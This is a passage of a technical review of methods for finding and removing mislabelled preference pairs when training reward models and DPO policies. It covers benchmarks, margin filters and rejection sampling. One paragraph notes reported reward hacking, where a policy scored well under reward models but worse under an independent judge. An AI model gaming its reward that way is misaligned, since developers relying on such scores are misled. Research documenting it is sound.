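The advantage grows with the flip rate on helpfulness and summaries, as expected if the filter is finding flipped labels. With 300 prompts, each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. These results are for only one of CRM's two policies. Without added flips, the other won 80%, 69% and 48%, about the same as ordinary DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, it won 81%, 73% and 47%, so the benefit at high flip rates doesn't depend on which policy the researchers report.

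### Why ROPO's loss did badly here

Zhang and colleagues included ROPO's loss in their comparisons. At a flip rate of 40%, reward models trained with it averaged 57.7% over five tests, compared with 62.8% for ordinary training. One of the scores for ordinary training seems to be a copying error, because its whole row is identical to a row for another dataset with no added flips. Without that test, ordinary training still averages higher, at 61.9% compared with 58.3% for ROPO's loss.

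In Liang and colleagues' own results, by contrast, ROPO held up well at the same flip rate. But Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't test the whole method, since their list of training objectives gives only ROPO's loss, without the filtering or the new pairs.

ROPO's loss may also work less well for reward models than for policies. In DPO, the constant β, here 0.1, helps to keep implicit margins small early in training. A reward model's scores have no such scaling and can soon reach the range where the loss gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts. If the model has begun to score the wrong responses higher by then, correct labels do less to reverse the mistake.

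The choice of dataset probably matters too. The failure was worst on HH-RLHF, where accuracy was 52.8% on held-out pairs and 51.3% on RewardBench, hardly better than guessing. Counting the errors already in HH-RLHF, about 45% of the labels may have been wrong, which is close to the point where ROPO's loss starts to reinforce the wrong preference. Liang and colleagues used UltraFeedback but not HH-RLHF. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, ROPO's loss scored 65.3% at the same flip rate, higher than ordinary training (62.6%) and CRM (64.1%).

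### Three reward models for robot learning

Robot learning provides a second comparison between peer selection and self-selection. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms to press a button, open a drawer and use a hammer. Each preference pair was two short clips of the robot's behaviour, with a label for which clip was closer to the goal. A script assigned the labels using the true reward, and the researchers then flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of them.

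TREND trains three reward models in a cycle, with each model passing the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss to the next. The models start from different weights and receive the data in different orders, which is meant to keep them from becoming alike.

At a flip rate of 40%, about 80% of the labels that TREND kept on the hammer task were correct. Out of 1,000 pairs, TREND would keep 480 correct labels and 120 wrong ones, and remove 280 wrong labels and 120 correct ones. When each model selected pairs for itself instead of for another model, the success rate on the same task was lower, but still higher than without a filter. The unfiltered method in that comparison appears to have had no demonstrations, so the lack of filtering may not account for all of its disadvantage.

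Demonstrations are the other part of TREND. The robot first learns to imitate between one and three expert demonstrations, depending on the task, and continues to imitate them during reinforcement learning. The demonstrations don't pass through the preference filter, so they guide the policy in a way that wrong labels can't affect. On the button task with 40% of the labels flipped, the method without a filter or demonstrations failed completely. The three-model filter alone succeeded about 40% of the time, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. With a demonstration and no filter, the robot avoided total failure but didn't perform well.

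Huang and colleagues also replaced the script with Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model that can interpret images. This test is more informative than random flips because the errors came from a real labeler. On the drawer task, 36.4% of Gemini's labels were wrong, but TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for a method that had one demonstration but no filter. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND also struggled.

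### Comparing a label with similar responses

Peer selection did much less well in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 methods for handling wrong labels with ordinary training and with its own method, SelectiveRM. Each label marks a single response as good or bad, so there are no preference pairs. The table shows how much of the variation in the test labels each method explained (R²) after the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels. ILDE, which smooths labels instead of selecting data, was the strongest of the existing methods on this measure.

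| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Co-teaching was only slightly better than ordinary training. The setup may have put it at a disadvantage, because every method trained a small network on the same fixed numerical representations of the responses. Two co-taught networks could therefore differ only in their last few layers, which limits how different their mistakes can be. The comparison has no version of co-teaching in which each network selects its own data, so we can't tell whether having the networks select data for each other helped.

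SelectiveRM uses one reward model and checks each label against the model's predictions for similar responses. Matching the label rᵢ of response i with the predicted reward r̂ⱼ of response j has the cost

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ),

where z is a response's numerical representation and ℓ is the loss. The method looks for the cheapest overall matching that covers only a set share of the data, such as 80% when it estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong. It leaves out the labels that are most expensive to match. A label can stay even if the model's prediction for that response contradicts it, provided that the prediction for a close neighbour supports it.

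This gives the filter some protection against isolated errors in the model's predictions, without a second model. It protects a correct label less well when the response is unusual, because there are no close neighbours to support the label. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, since similar responses will then support the same mistake.

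## Existing datasets: what reward models reject and what removing it achieves

Even in a dataset without planted errors, researchers can find the pairs where reward models contradict the preference label, check those labels with another judge, and train policies without those pairs. Wang and colleagues took the first two steps for HH-RLHF, and later filters used their method of averaging margins over several reward models.

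### Ten reward models and the labels they contradict

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-2-7B on the same pairs, each in a different random order, and averaged the ten margins for every pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs.

Yeh and colleagues also judged 25% of their relabelled sample to be reversed, but there is no evidence that these are the same kinds of pair. The ten models had also been trained on the pairs they scored. Training pushes each pair's margin towards agreement with its label, so models not trained on these pairs would probably disagree with more of the labels. For example, the ordinary reward model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments disagreed with 32% of held-out HH-RLHF labels.

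As a check by another judge, Wang and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by average margin into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 which response in each pair was better. The last two columns show GPT-4's rate of agreement as numbers of pairs.

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the label | Labels supported | Labels contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margins | 16.4% | 82 | 418 |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% | 272 | 228 |
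| Highest margins | 95.6% | 478 | 22 |

Another capable judge therefore tends to reject the labels of pairs with very low margins. But the lowest group is only about 3% of the held-out pairs. Near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the label slightly more often than not, so a filter set at zero also removes many pairs whose labels are about as likely to be right as wrong. Wang and colleagues give no agreement rate for negative margins as a whole, so we can't tell how many of the 25% are mislabeled.

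When GPT-4 compared the responses of trained policies, it agreed with human judges 91% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. This supports using GPT-4 as a judge, but it doesn't rule out a bias that GPT-4 shares with the reward models.

### Training on the contradicted pairs alone

Wang and colleagues then divided the training set into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths had held-out accuracy below 50%, worse than guessing. The next two scored about 50%, and the rest did clearly better. The highest tenth didn't produce the best model, apparently because the model overfitted to the easy pairs. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths, those pairs became about as useful as ordinary ones.

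Selection alone could produce much of this result. Suppose four fifths of annotators prefer detailed answers, one fifth prefer short ones, and everyone labels sincerely. The ten models learn to prefer detail and give negative margins to the labels that favour short answers. A new model trained only on those labels learns to prefer short answers, so it scores below chance on held-out pairs, where most labels favour detail. Reversing the labels fixes this, even though none of them was a mistake. The experiment shows that the labels on the lowest fifth of pairs conflict with the dataset's main pattern, but the evidence that they are wrong comes from GPT-4.

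GPT-4's verdicts also suggest that reversing labels should help in the lowest group but not near zero. If the verdicts are correct, the lowest group has 336 more wrong labels than right ones, and reversal would give it 336 more right than wrong. Near zero, reversal would turn a surplus of 44 right labels into a surplus of 44 wrong ones. Removal would bring both differences to zero.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the published version of this study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested policies trained with corrected reward models. One reward model was trained on data with the lowest-margin labels reversed, and another on soft labels, which replace each recorded label with the probability σ(m) from the ten-model average. The table shows each policy's wins, ties and losses against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, judged by GPT-4-turbo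 on 100 prompts per test.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 |
| Soft labels | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

Reversal greatly improved results on harmful prompts but did not improve helpfulness, and its small lead on summaries could be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions, the policy won 55.2% of comparisons against an ordinarily trained one, though its responses were also longer (364 tokens on average, compared with 338).

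The soft labels did at least as well, although the recorded labels no longer affect training directly, because swapping a pair's label also flips the sign of its margin and leaves the loss unchanged. The new reward model copies the ten-model average, so its success doesn't depend on whether that average has found any mistakes.

On held-out pairs with their original human labels, the uncorrected reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the corrected ones, but not on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fitting noise, but the model had never seen the held-out pairs, so it couldn't have memorised their errors. It must have learned something regular about how the annotators chose, which could be a shared bias or a preference that GPT-4 lacks. Accuracy fell after about 4,500 training steps, roughly one pass through the data, as expected if the model began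 to memorise individual labels on the second pass.

None of these policy tests compares reversal with removal.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

PrefCleanBench, a benchmark by Yeh and Li, compares policies trained on cleaned preference data with policies trained on the original data. It covers HH-RLHF (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996 pairs built around harmful requests) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). After cleaning a dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO for one pass. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the policy's responses, and GPT-4o compared them with those of a policy trained on the original data.

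Three of the approaches matter most here:

- Margin: the method removes or reverses the pairs with the lowest average implicit margin under eight DPO-trained models.
- Majority vote: the method removes or reverses a pair if at least four of the six public reward models contradict its label.
- Complex prompts: a tagging model describes each prompt, and the method keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags. It uses no reward model and never looks at the labels.

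The table shows the average reward, followed by the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the new policy or called a tie.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Margin, removed | 6.333 (68.0%) | 3.889 (68.0%) | 6.482 (66.5%) | 6.534 (63.5%) |
| Margin, reversed | 5.248 (52.0%) | 4.114 (69.0%) | 6.125 (64.5%) | 5.207 (46.5%) |
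| Majority vote, removed | 7.287 (70.5%) | 4.253 (65.0%) | 8.478 (77.0%) | 6.834 (75.0%) |
| Majority vote, reversed | 7.010 (69.5%) | 4.028 (63.5%) | 3.179 (55.0%) | 5.458 (49.5%) |
| Complex prompts | 6.720 (76.0%) | 4.001 (63.5%) | 7.034 (78.0%) | 6.518 (55.0%) |

Majority-vote removal had the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Margin-based removal raised the reward slightly on three datasets but lowered it on UltraFeedback, from 4.109 to 3.889.

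Yeh and Li also scored the policies with two other reward models, and these results gave weaker support for margin-based removal. Under both models, it scored higher than no cleaning on HH-RLHF but lower on the other three datasets. Majority-vote removal beat no cleaning in seven of the eight comparisons and was slightly behind in the eighth (0.560 against 0.563 on UltraFeedback).

Yeh and Li credit the vote's success to using several reward models instead of one, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the margin method averages eight. A more likely reason is that those eight models were trained on the labels they were used to check, while the six public models in the vote were trained on other data. The public models were also among the best available, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Voting was also faster, taking under 6 hours on four H200 processors for HH-RLHF, compared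 with up to 16 for the margins.

Majority-vote removal also worked with other training methods, raising the average reward in 26 of 28 cases across seven alternatives to DPO and the four datasets. With four other base models, it raised reward in all eight tests on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF both contain many harmful requests, so the committee may have found more obvious labelling mistakes there, or it may rank refusals higher more consistently than the annotators did.

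### Removal against reversal

Five of the benchmark's detection methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that reverses them. Removing the pairs gave a higher average reward than reversing them in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions, or requests for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Reversing the label can't repair such a pair. Some of the other flagged labels were correct, and reversal made them wrong.

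The training procedure probably makes reversing labels more harmful. The policy first learns to imitate the chosen responses, so reversing a label trains it to imitate a response that annotators rejected. In PKU-SafeRLHF, that response may be dangerous advice. This could help explain why majority-vote reversal cut the reward on that dataset from 6.318 to 3.179.

Wang and colleagues' good results with reversal are compatible with this. Their reward models never imitated responses, and they reversed the labels of the pairs with the lowest margins, where GPT-4 rejected most of the labels. The committee flags a pair whenever four of its six members contradict the label, even if the scores are nearly equal. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models also improved with reversed labels.

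In the benchmark, the average reward dropped to 3.273 when Yeh and Li removed only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that all six models contradicted. This is hard to explain, because majority-vote removal takes out those same pairs and others, yet it raised the reward to 8.478. The drop also appears with the two additional scorers, so the main scorer isn't the cause. Yeh and Li report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much any single figure would change in a second run.

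The benchmark also included GPT-4o as a filter, which removed pairs when it scored the rejected response higher. This raised the average reward on three datasets but lowered it on HelpSteer2, from 6.509 to 5.657. Yeh and Li read 100 HH-RLHF pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality, often because both were harmful. They argue that GPT-4o keeps about half of such pairs by chance, while the committee removes more of them because its votes are mixed.

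Chance can't explain the committee's advantage over a single judge. If six models each choose at random, at least four contradict the label in 22 of 64 cases, or 34%, while a single judge choosing at random contradicts it in 50%. Even if the six models tend to vote together, the committee can't contradict the label more than 50% of the time unless the models lean against it.

### How many pairs to remove

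Yeh and Li varied the share of pairs that the margin filter removed. The table again gives the average reward, with the rate of wins and ties in brackets.

| Dataset | No cleaning | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 6.143 (57.0%) | 5.931 (66.5%) | 6.333 (68.0%) | 6.057 (66.0%) |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.992 (58.0%) | 3.889 (68.0%) | 3.842 (61.5%) | 3.731 (62.0%) |
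| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 5.998 (65.0%) | 6.482 (66.5%) | 5.884 (67.0%) | 5.870 (70.5%) |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 (46.0%) | 6.534 (63.5%) | 6.401 (60.0%) | 6.544 (61.5%) |

The average reward rose in only 6 of the 16 cases. On UltraFeedback it fell further with every cut. On HH-RLHF it moved up and down by 0.2 to 0.4 between neighbouring settings, about as much as the gain at 30%, so the gain may be due to chance in one training run.

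Yeh and Li find that removing 20% to 30% of pairs works best, and they say this matches the known amount of noise in HH-RLHF. They take that amount from Wang and colleagues, whose 25% figure is the share of pairs with negative margins. The match is therefore between two margin filters and is weak evidence of how many labels are wrong.

For margin-based removal, the main comparison uses the best of these four settings, selected after the results were in. No single measure explains the choice on both datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Yeh and Li report the 20% cut, which had the highest reward, although the 40% cut had the highest rate of wins and ties. For UltraFeedback they also report the 20% cut, which had the highest rate of wins and ties but not the highest reward. Majority voting has no such setting to adjust, so the selection favours the margin filter, which still did worse than majority voting.

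### Ties, scorers and the missing control

The combined rates of wins and ties make filtering look more effective than it is. If two equally good policies tie on a share t of the prompts, each wins half of the rest, so each has a combined rate of (1 + t)/2. With ties on 30% of prompts, a filter with no effect would still score 65%. The published rates don't separate ties from wins, so the right baseline is unknown, but it is above 50%.

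On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored between 58% and 69%, although ten of them lowered the average reward. Across the whole benchmark, 45 of the 52 rates were above 50%, but 30 of the 52 average rewards were lower than without cleaning. In one test with a different training method, majority-vote removal on HelpSteer2 scored 70.5% while the reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305. Each rate is based on only 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.4 percentage points.

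The average reward avoids the problem of ties but depends on another reward model's preferences. The main scorer wasn't on the committee, but public reward models may have similar preferences, and one of the two additional scorers belongs to the same family (QRM) as a committee member. The committee may therefore select data that suits evaluation by a reward model. GPT-4o's judgements provide a partial check against this. They also favour majority-vote removal on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, with rates of 77.0% and 75.0%, well above those of most other methods.

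The prompt filter's results raise a more basic doubt about whether filtering helps by removing wrong labels, because this filter doesn't check labels. On HH-RLHF it kept 6,000 of 160,800 pairs, under 4%. The policy trained on those pairs had a higher average reward than the one trained on the full dataset, and the best rate of wins and ties of any method (76.0%). The filter also had the best rate on PKU-SafeRLHF. Across all eight training methods, including DPO, it raised the average reward in 25 of 32 cases.

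Wrong labels can't be the main explanation unless they are much rarer on complex prompts. Better prompts may help in themselves, and so may shorter training. With 64 pairs per update, 6,000 pairs give about 94 DPO updates, while the full dataset gives about 2,500. Any method that discards many pairs leaves the policy closer to its starting point, which could improve its responses whether or not the labels are correct.

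Majority-vote removal produced good policies on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it is unknown how much of the improvement came from removing wrong labels. Removing the same number of pairs at random would test this, but the benchmark includes no such control. Yeh and Li also don't report what share of pairs the committee removed, so readers can't tell how many pairs a fair random control should remove.

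### Keeping only the clearest pairs

Two other studies include random controls, but their filters remove many pairs besides those with contradicted labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the two responses' scores. They kept the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest differences, preserving the original balance of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' responses with the dataset's chosen responses on 512 prompts.

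The table shows the win rates and, in brackets, the share of pairs kept. Lin and colleagues chose the best share after seeing the results, but they did so for the random subsets too.

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
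| Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The filter beat the best random subset by 6 to 11 points, so the scores identified pairs worth keeping. Mistral's random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, so comparing the filter only with the full dataset would have put its gain at 10.7 points instead of 6.3.

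It is less clear whether the filter removed wrong labels. As defined, it is a gap filter, so it would keep a pair whose label the reward model strongly contradicts, like the one about studying for a test. But when Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest differences, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. Near ties should give about 50%, as they did for Wang and colleagues, who saw accuracy below chance only with negative margins. Lin and colleagues may therefore have sorted by the signed margin in practice.

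If people prefer the chosen response with probability p, training on the recorded label sets p to 1. For a pair with margin m, this changes the loss by (1 − p)m. In their theoretical argument for the filter, Lin and colleagues average the squares of (1 − p) and m separately, and conclude that pairs with high and similar values of p are best. But they also set p = σ(m), so the two quantities depend on each other and can't be averaged separately. The error (1 − p)m is zero for an exact tie, largest at a margin of about 1.28 and small again for large margins. On this calculation, near ties aren't the pairs to remove, so the case for the filter rests on the experiments.

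Deng and colleagues kept far fewer pairs, training Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways. GPT-4 judged the results. They computed one set of margins with an outside reward model from the Skywork series, and a set of implicit margins with a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
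| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Outside model: highest margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Outside model: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Outside model: lowest margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit: highest margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit: lowest margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both sources combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

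On summaries, training on 2,000 random pairs beat training on the full dataset by almost 10 points. Removing many pairs can evidently improve a policy even when they are removed at random, which makes the missing control in PrefCleanBench a more serious problem.

Training on the pairs with the lowest margins was worse than training on random pairs in every case, in line with Wang and colleagues' results. How much worse depended on the filtering model. On HH-RLHF, a policy trained on the pairs with the outside model's lowest margins still won 69.8% of comparisons, while one trained on the pairs with the lowest implicit margins won 32.0%. The pairs with the outside model's highest margins also did slightly worse than random pairs on HH-RLHF. On summaries, the pairs with the highest implicit margins did worse than random instead. Neither type of margin was reliable on all three datasets.

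Deng and colleagues' own method converts each source's margin into a probability pᵢ that the label is right and combines them as

Π pᵢ / (Π pᵢ + Π (1 − pᵢ)).

Two sources that each give a probability of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.79. A very low margin counts as a probability of zero, so a single source can rule a pair out. This combination was the best or close to the best on each dataset.

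In a larger test, Llama-3-8B was trained on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs, a tenth of the dataset. Its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long responses, was 12.3% with randomly chosen pairs and 19.5% with pairs chosen by the combined method. Training on the full dataset gave 17.3%. Most of the 90% of pairs that the method discards must have acceptable labels, so its success is mainly evidence that models learn more per example from clear pairs.

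Training loss fell as quickly on the lowest-margin pairs as on the highest-margin pairs, but stayed high on pairs with margins near zero. The labels that reward models contradict are therefore consistent enough to learn from, and small-loss selection would have trouble detecting them in a dataset where they were common.

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, filter pairs using the margin before and after training. They define the margin as the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's, with no correction for the starting model. They remove a pair if this margin is negative under the starting model and falls further after training on all the data. The change in margin is the implicit margin divided by β, so this is a signed filter on the implicit margin, restricted to pairs whose chosen response was less probable than the rejected one at the start. Longer responses usually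 have lower probabilities, so the filter will tend to keep a contradicted pair whose chosen response is the shorter one.

A second step randomly removes some of the pairs whose margins are still small. The formula as printed would remove pairs with large margins instead. Ru and colleagues' margins are so widely spread that this would discard most of the data, but they report removing 6%, so the sign is probably a misprint.

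Ru and colleagues tested the filter with 8,000 HH-RLHF pairs and four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Removing 6% of the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.1 to 3.7 points. When they also arranged each batch to contain a wide range of margins, the filter added only 0.0 to 1.6 points. With the smallest Llama model, removing 10% worked best, and larger cuts did worse. They did not compare any of these cuts with random removal.

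## Rejection sampling: building preference pairs with a reward model

A reward model can write the labels as well as check them. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the scores decide which two form a training pair. The response with the higher score becomes the chosen one. Every reward margin is then positive under the filtering model, so a signed filter set at zero would remove nothing, and only the size of the gap is left to select on. (ROPO also generates responses to replace the ones it discards, but it always labels the original as better.)

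### Accepting responses by their reward

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, started from a mismatch in DPO. Its loss estimates the best policy for a given reward, and the ideal training pairs for that estimate would come from the best policy itself. Human preference data come from other models. Their method, RSO, approximates the missing samples. A reward model trained on human pairs scores 64 responses from the starting model, and RSO accepts each response with probability

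exp((r − r_max) / β)

until it has eight. Here r_max is the highest score among the responses not yet accepted. The formula follows from the one for the best policy, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β). With β = 0.5, the usual setting, a response that scores 0.5 below the top one has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 2 below has a 2% chance. A very large β accepts everything, and a β near zero accepts only the highest scores, so β expresses how far the developer trusts the reward model. The eight responses form four pairs, which the same reward model labels.

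The table compares policies trained on human pairs, on generated pairs without the acceptance rule, and with RSO. The first three columns give win rates against the datasets' reference responses. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which human raters picked that policy's response as the best of the three.

| Task and training pairs | Labelling reward model | Second reward model | PaLM 2-L | Human raters |
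|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human pairs | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 21% |
| Summaries, generated pairs | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% | 10% |
| Summaries, RSO | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 48% |
| Dialogue, human pairs | 51.6% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Dialogue, generated pairs | 85.1% | 58.7% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Dialogue, RSO | 86.9% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 31% |

As measured by the Google language model PaLM 2-L, most of the gain on dialogue came from replacing the human pairs with generated ones. The acceptance rule added only 1.4 points on dialogue and 2.8 on summaries.

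The labelling model's win rates are the least informative, because that model was also used to select the best checkpoint from each run. The second reward model was trained on the same human pairs and may favour the same responses. PaLM 2-L and the human raters are more independent, and both ranked RSO first. But on dialogue, the labelling model's win rate was 28 points higher than PaLM 2-L's for the policy trained on human pairs and 46 points higher for RSO. On summaries, all three automatic judges rated the policy trained on generated pairs above the one trained on human pairs, but the human raters chose it half as often as the other.

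Liu and colleagues also tried a tournament, in which the winners of the first comparisons are compared with each other and so appear in more pairs. RSO's win rate rose by a point according to the labelling model but fell slightly according to PaLM 2-L. They report reward hacking on summaries with the hinge loss, which did better than DPO's loss according to the reward models but worse according to PaLM 2-L. That difference was largest when the policy trained on the human pairs, so the generated labels can't have been its main cause.

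### Keeping every pair with a wide gap

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) selects pairs instead of single responses. The starting model generates 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs, and RS-DPO keeps every pair for which σ(gap/τ) exceeds a threshold, where the gap is the difference between the two responses' reward scores. With τ = 1, thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 correspond to gaps of 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20. On HH-RLHF prompts, these thresholds kept about 5%, 3% and 1% of the possible pairs. The number of pairs a prompt contributes depends on how widely its responses' scores are spread, and a prompt whose responses all score alike contributes none.

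The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 300 questions with those of text-davinci-003. The starting model won 60.2% of the comparisons. WebGPT is a set of questions that call for long answers. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training method | HH-RLHF prompts | WebGPT prompts, weaker reward model | WebGPT prompts, stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
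| DPO on the original labels | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| PPO | 69.2% | 65.2% | 69.8% |
| DPO, highest score against lowest | 72.5% | 69.2% | – |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.90 | 73.8% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 74.2% | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.80 | 79.7% | 72.9% | 67.6% |

Each figure has a standard error of 2.3 to 2.8 points. At a threshold of 0.85, RS-DPO beat the original labels by 7 to 9 points, but its lead over pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses could be due to chance. No threshold is clearly best. The lowest one did best in two columns and worst in the third, and on HH-RLHF prompts it raised the win rate but lowered GPT-4's average rating on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 5.49 to 5.36. Lowering the threshold also roughly doubles the number of pairs, which makes the threshold's own effect harder to isolate. In a separate test with an average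 of one pair per prompt, RS-DPO kept its advantage on MT-Bench, so more data doesn't fully explain that advantage.

The effect of a threshold again depends on the reward model. On the WebGPT prompts, a threshold of 0.90 kept 3,449 pairs with the weaker model and 12,611 with the stronger one, because the stronger model's scores were more spread out.

GPT-4 did not contribute to the labels. But these win rates are not corrected for length, so they would also rise if the reward model had led the policy to write longer answers.

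### Accepting pairs relative to the widest gap

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) at the payments company PayPal combine the two ideas in *Ada-RS*. For each prompt, their method accepts a pair with probability

exp((gap − largest gap) / β).

Suppose a prompt has three pairs, with reward gaps of 3, 2 and 0.5. With β = 1, Ada-RS would keep them with probabilities 1, 0.37 and 0.08. With β = 0.1, it would almost always keep only the pair with the largest gap. RS-DPO with a threshold of 0.85 would keep the first two pairs and drop the third.

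Because the rule is relative, it is least strict when the responses differ little in reward. Pairs with reward gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05 are kept with probabilities of 1, 0.90 and 0.78, whereas RS-DPO would drop all three. A learned reward model is most likely to mislabel pairs with gaps this small.

Ada-RS avoids much of this problem because it computes its reward with a rule. A response earns 1 point if it calls the right software tool with the right inputs, and loses a little for each sentence of reasoning. The penalty is heavier on prompts that the model usually gets right. Ada-RS uses a simulated shopping assistant built on Qwen3-8B and reports accuracy and length instead of win rates.

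| β | Pairs kept | Correct tool calls | Average output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 84.1% | 237 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86.3% | 233 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 89.2% | 88 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 89.7% | 85 |
| near 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 87 |

Keeping only the widest gaps worked at least as well as anything else, but training also needed an extra loss term to stabilise it. Without that term, accuracy at β = 0.1 was 63.8% and the policy reasoned at length every time. Ge and colleagues scored the policy by the same test of correctness, on new conversations. That is reasonable for a tool call, which is either right or wrong, but it provides little evidence about selection by a reward model with its own biases.

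### Filtered DPO and the quality of the chosen response

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing pairs and uses the policy's responses only for comparison. Before each epoch, the policy answers every prompt in the dataset. If a reward model scores that answer above the chosen response, the method permanently discards the pair. The reasoning is that DPO raises the probability of chosen responses, so a poor one limits the policy's improvement even when the rejected response is worse.

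The rejected response's score plays no part in the decision. Two invented pairs show how far this is from a test of the label:

| Chosen | Rejected | Policy's own | Reward margin | Filtered DPO | Signed filter at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −3 | keeps the pair | removes it |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | removes the pair | keeps it |

The experiments can't show any benefit from removing wrong labels, because a gold reward model labelled every pair and so none were wrong. Only the quality of the text varied. In the main test on HH-RLHF, a quarter of the responses came from the original dataset and the rest from the weaker starting model. GPT-4o preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 62.8% of helpfulness prompts with the filter and 54.3% without it, and on 94.4% and 89.1% of harmlessness prompts. Two people who didn't know which model had written each response also compared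 the two policies directly on 50 prompts of each kind. They favoured the filtered policy 66% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. Both judges are independent of the reward model, but the baseline was DPO on the whole dataset, and no control removed the same number of pairs at random.

Morimura and colleagues also tried discarding a pair only if the policy's answer outscored the chosen response by some margin. The discards became more accurate, but the filter missed more poor responses, and the policy did worse. Even without a margin, the filter caught a smaller share of the poor responses in each successive epoch. Morimura and colleagues attribute this to errors in the reward model that stay the same across epochs. If the reward model overrates a pair's chosen response, that pair stays in the dataset every epoch, so such pairs make up a growing share of the remaining data.

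### Why the worst response makes a poor comparison

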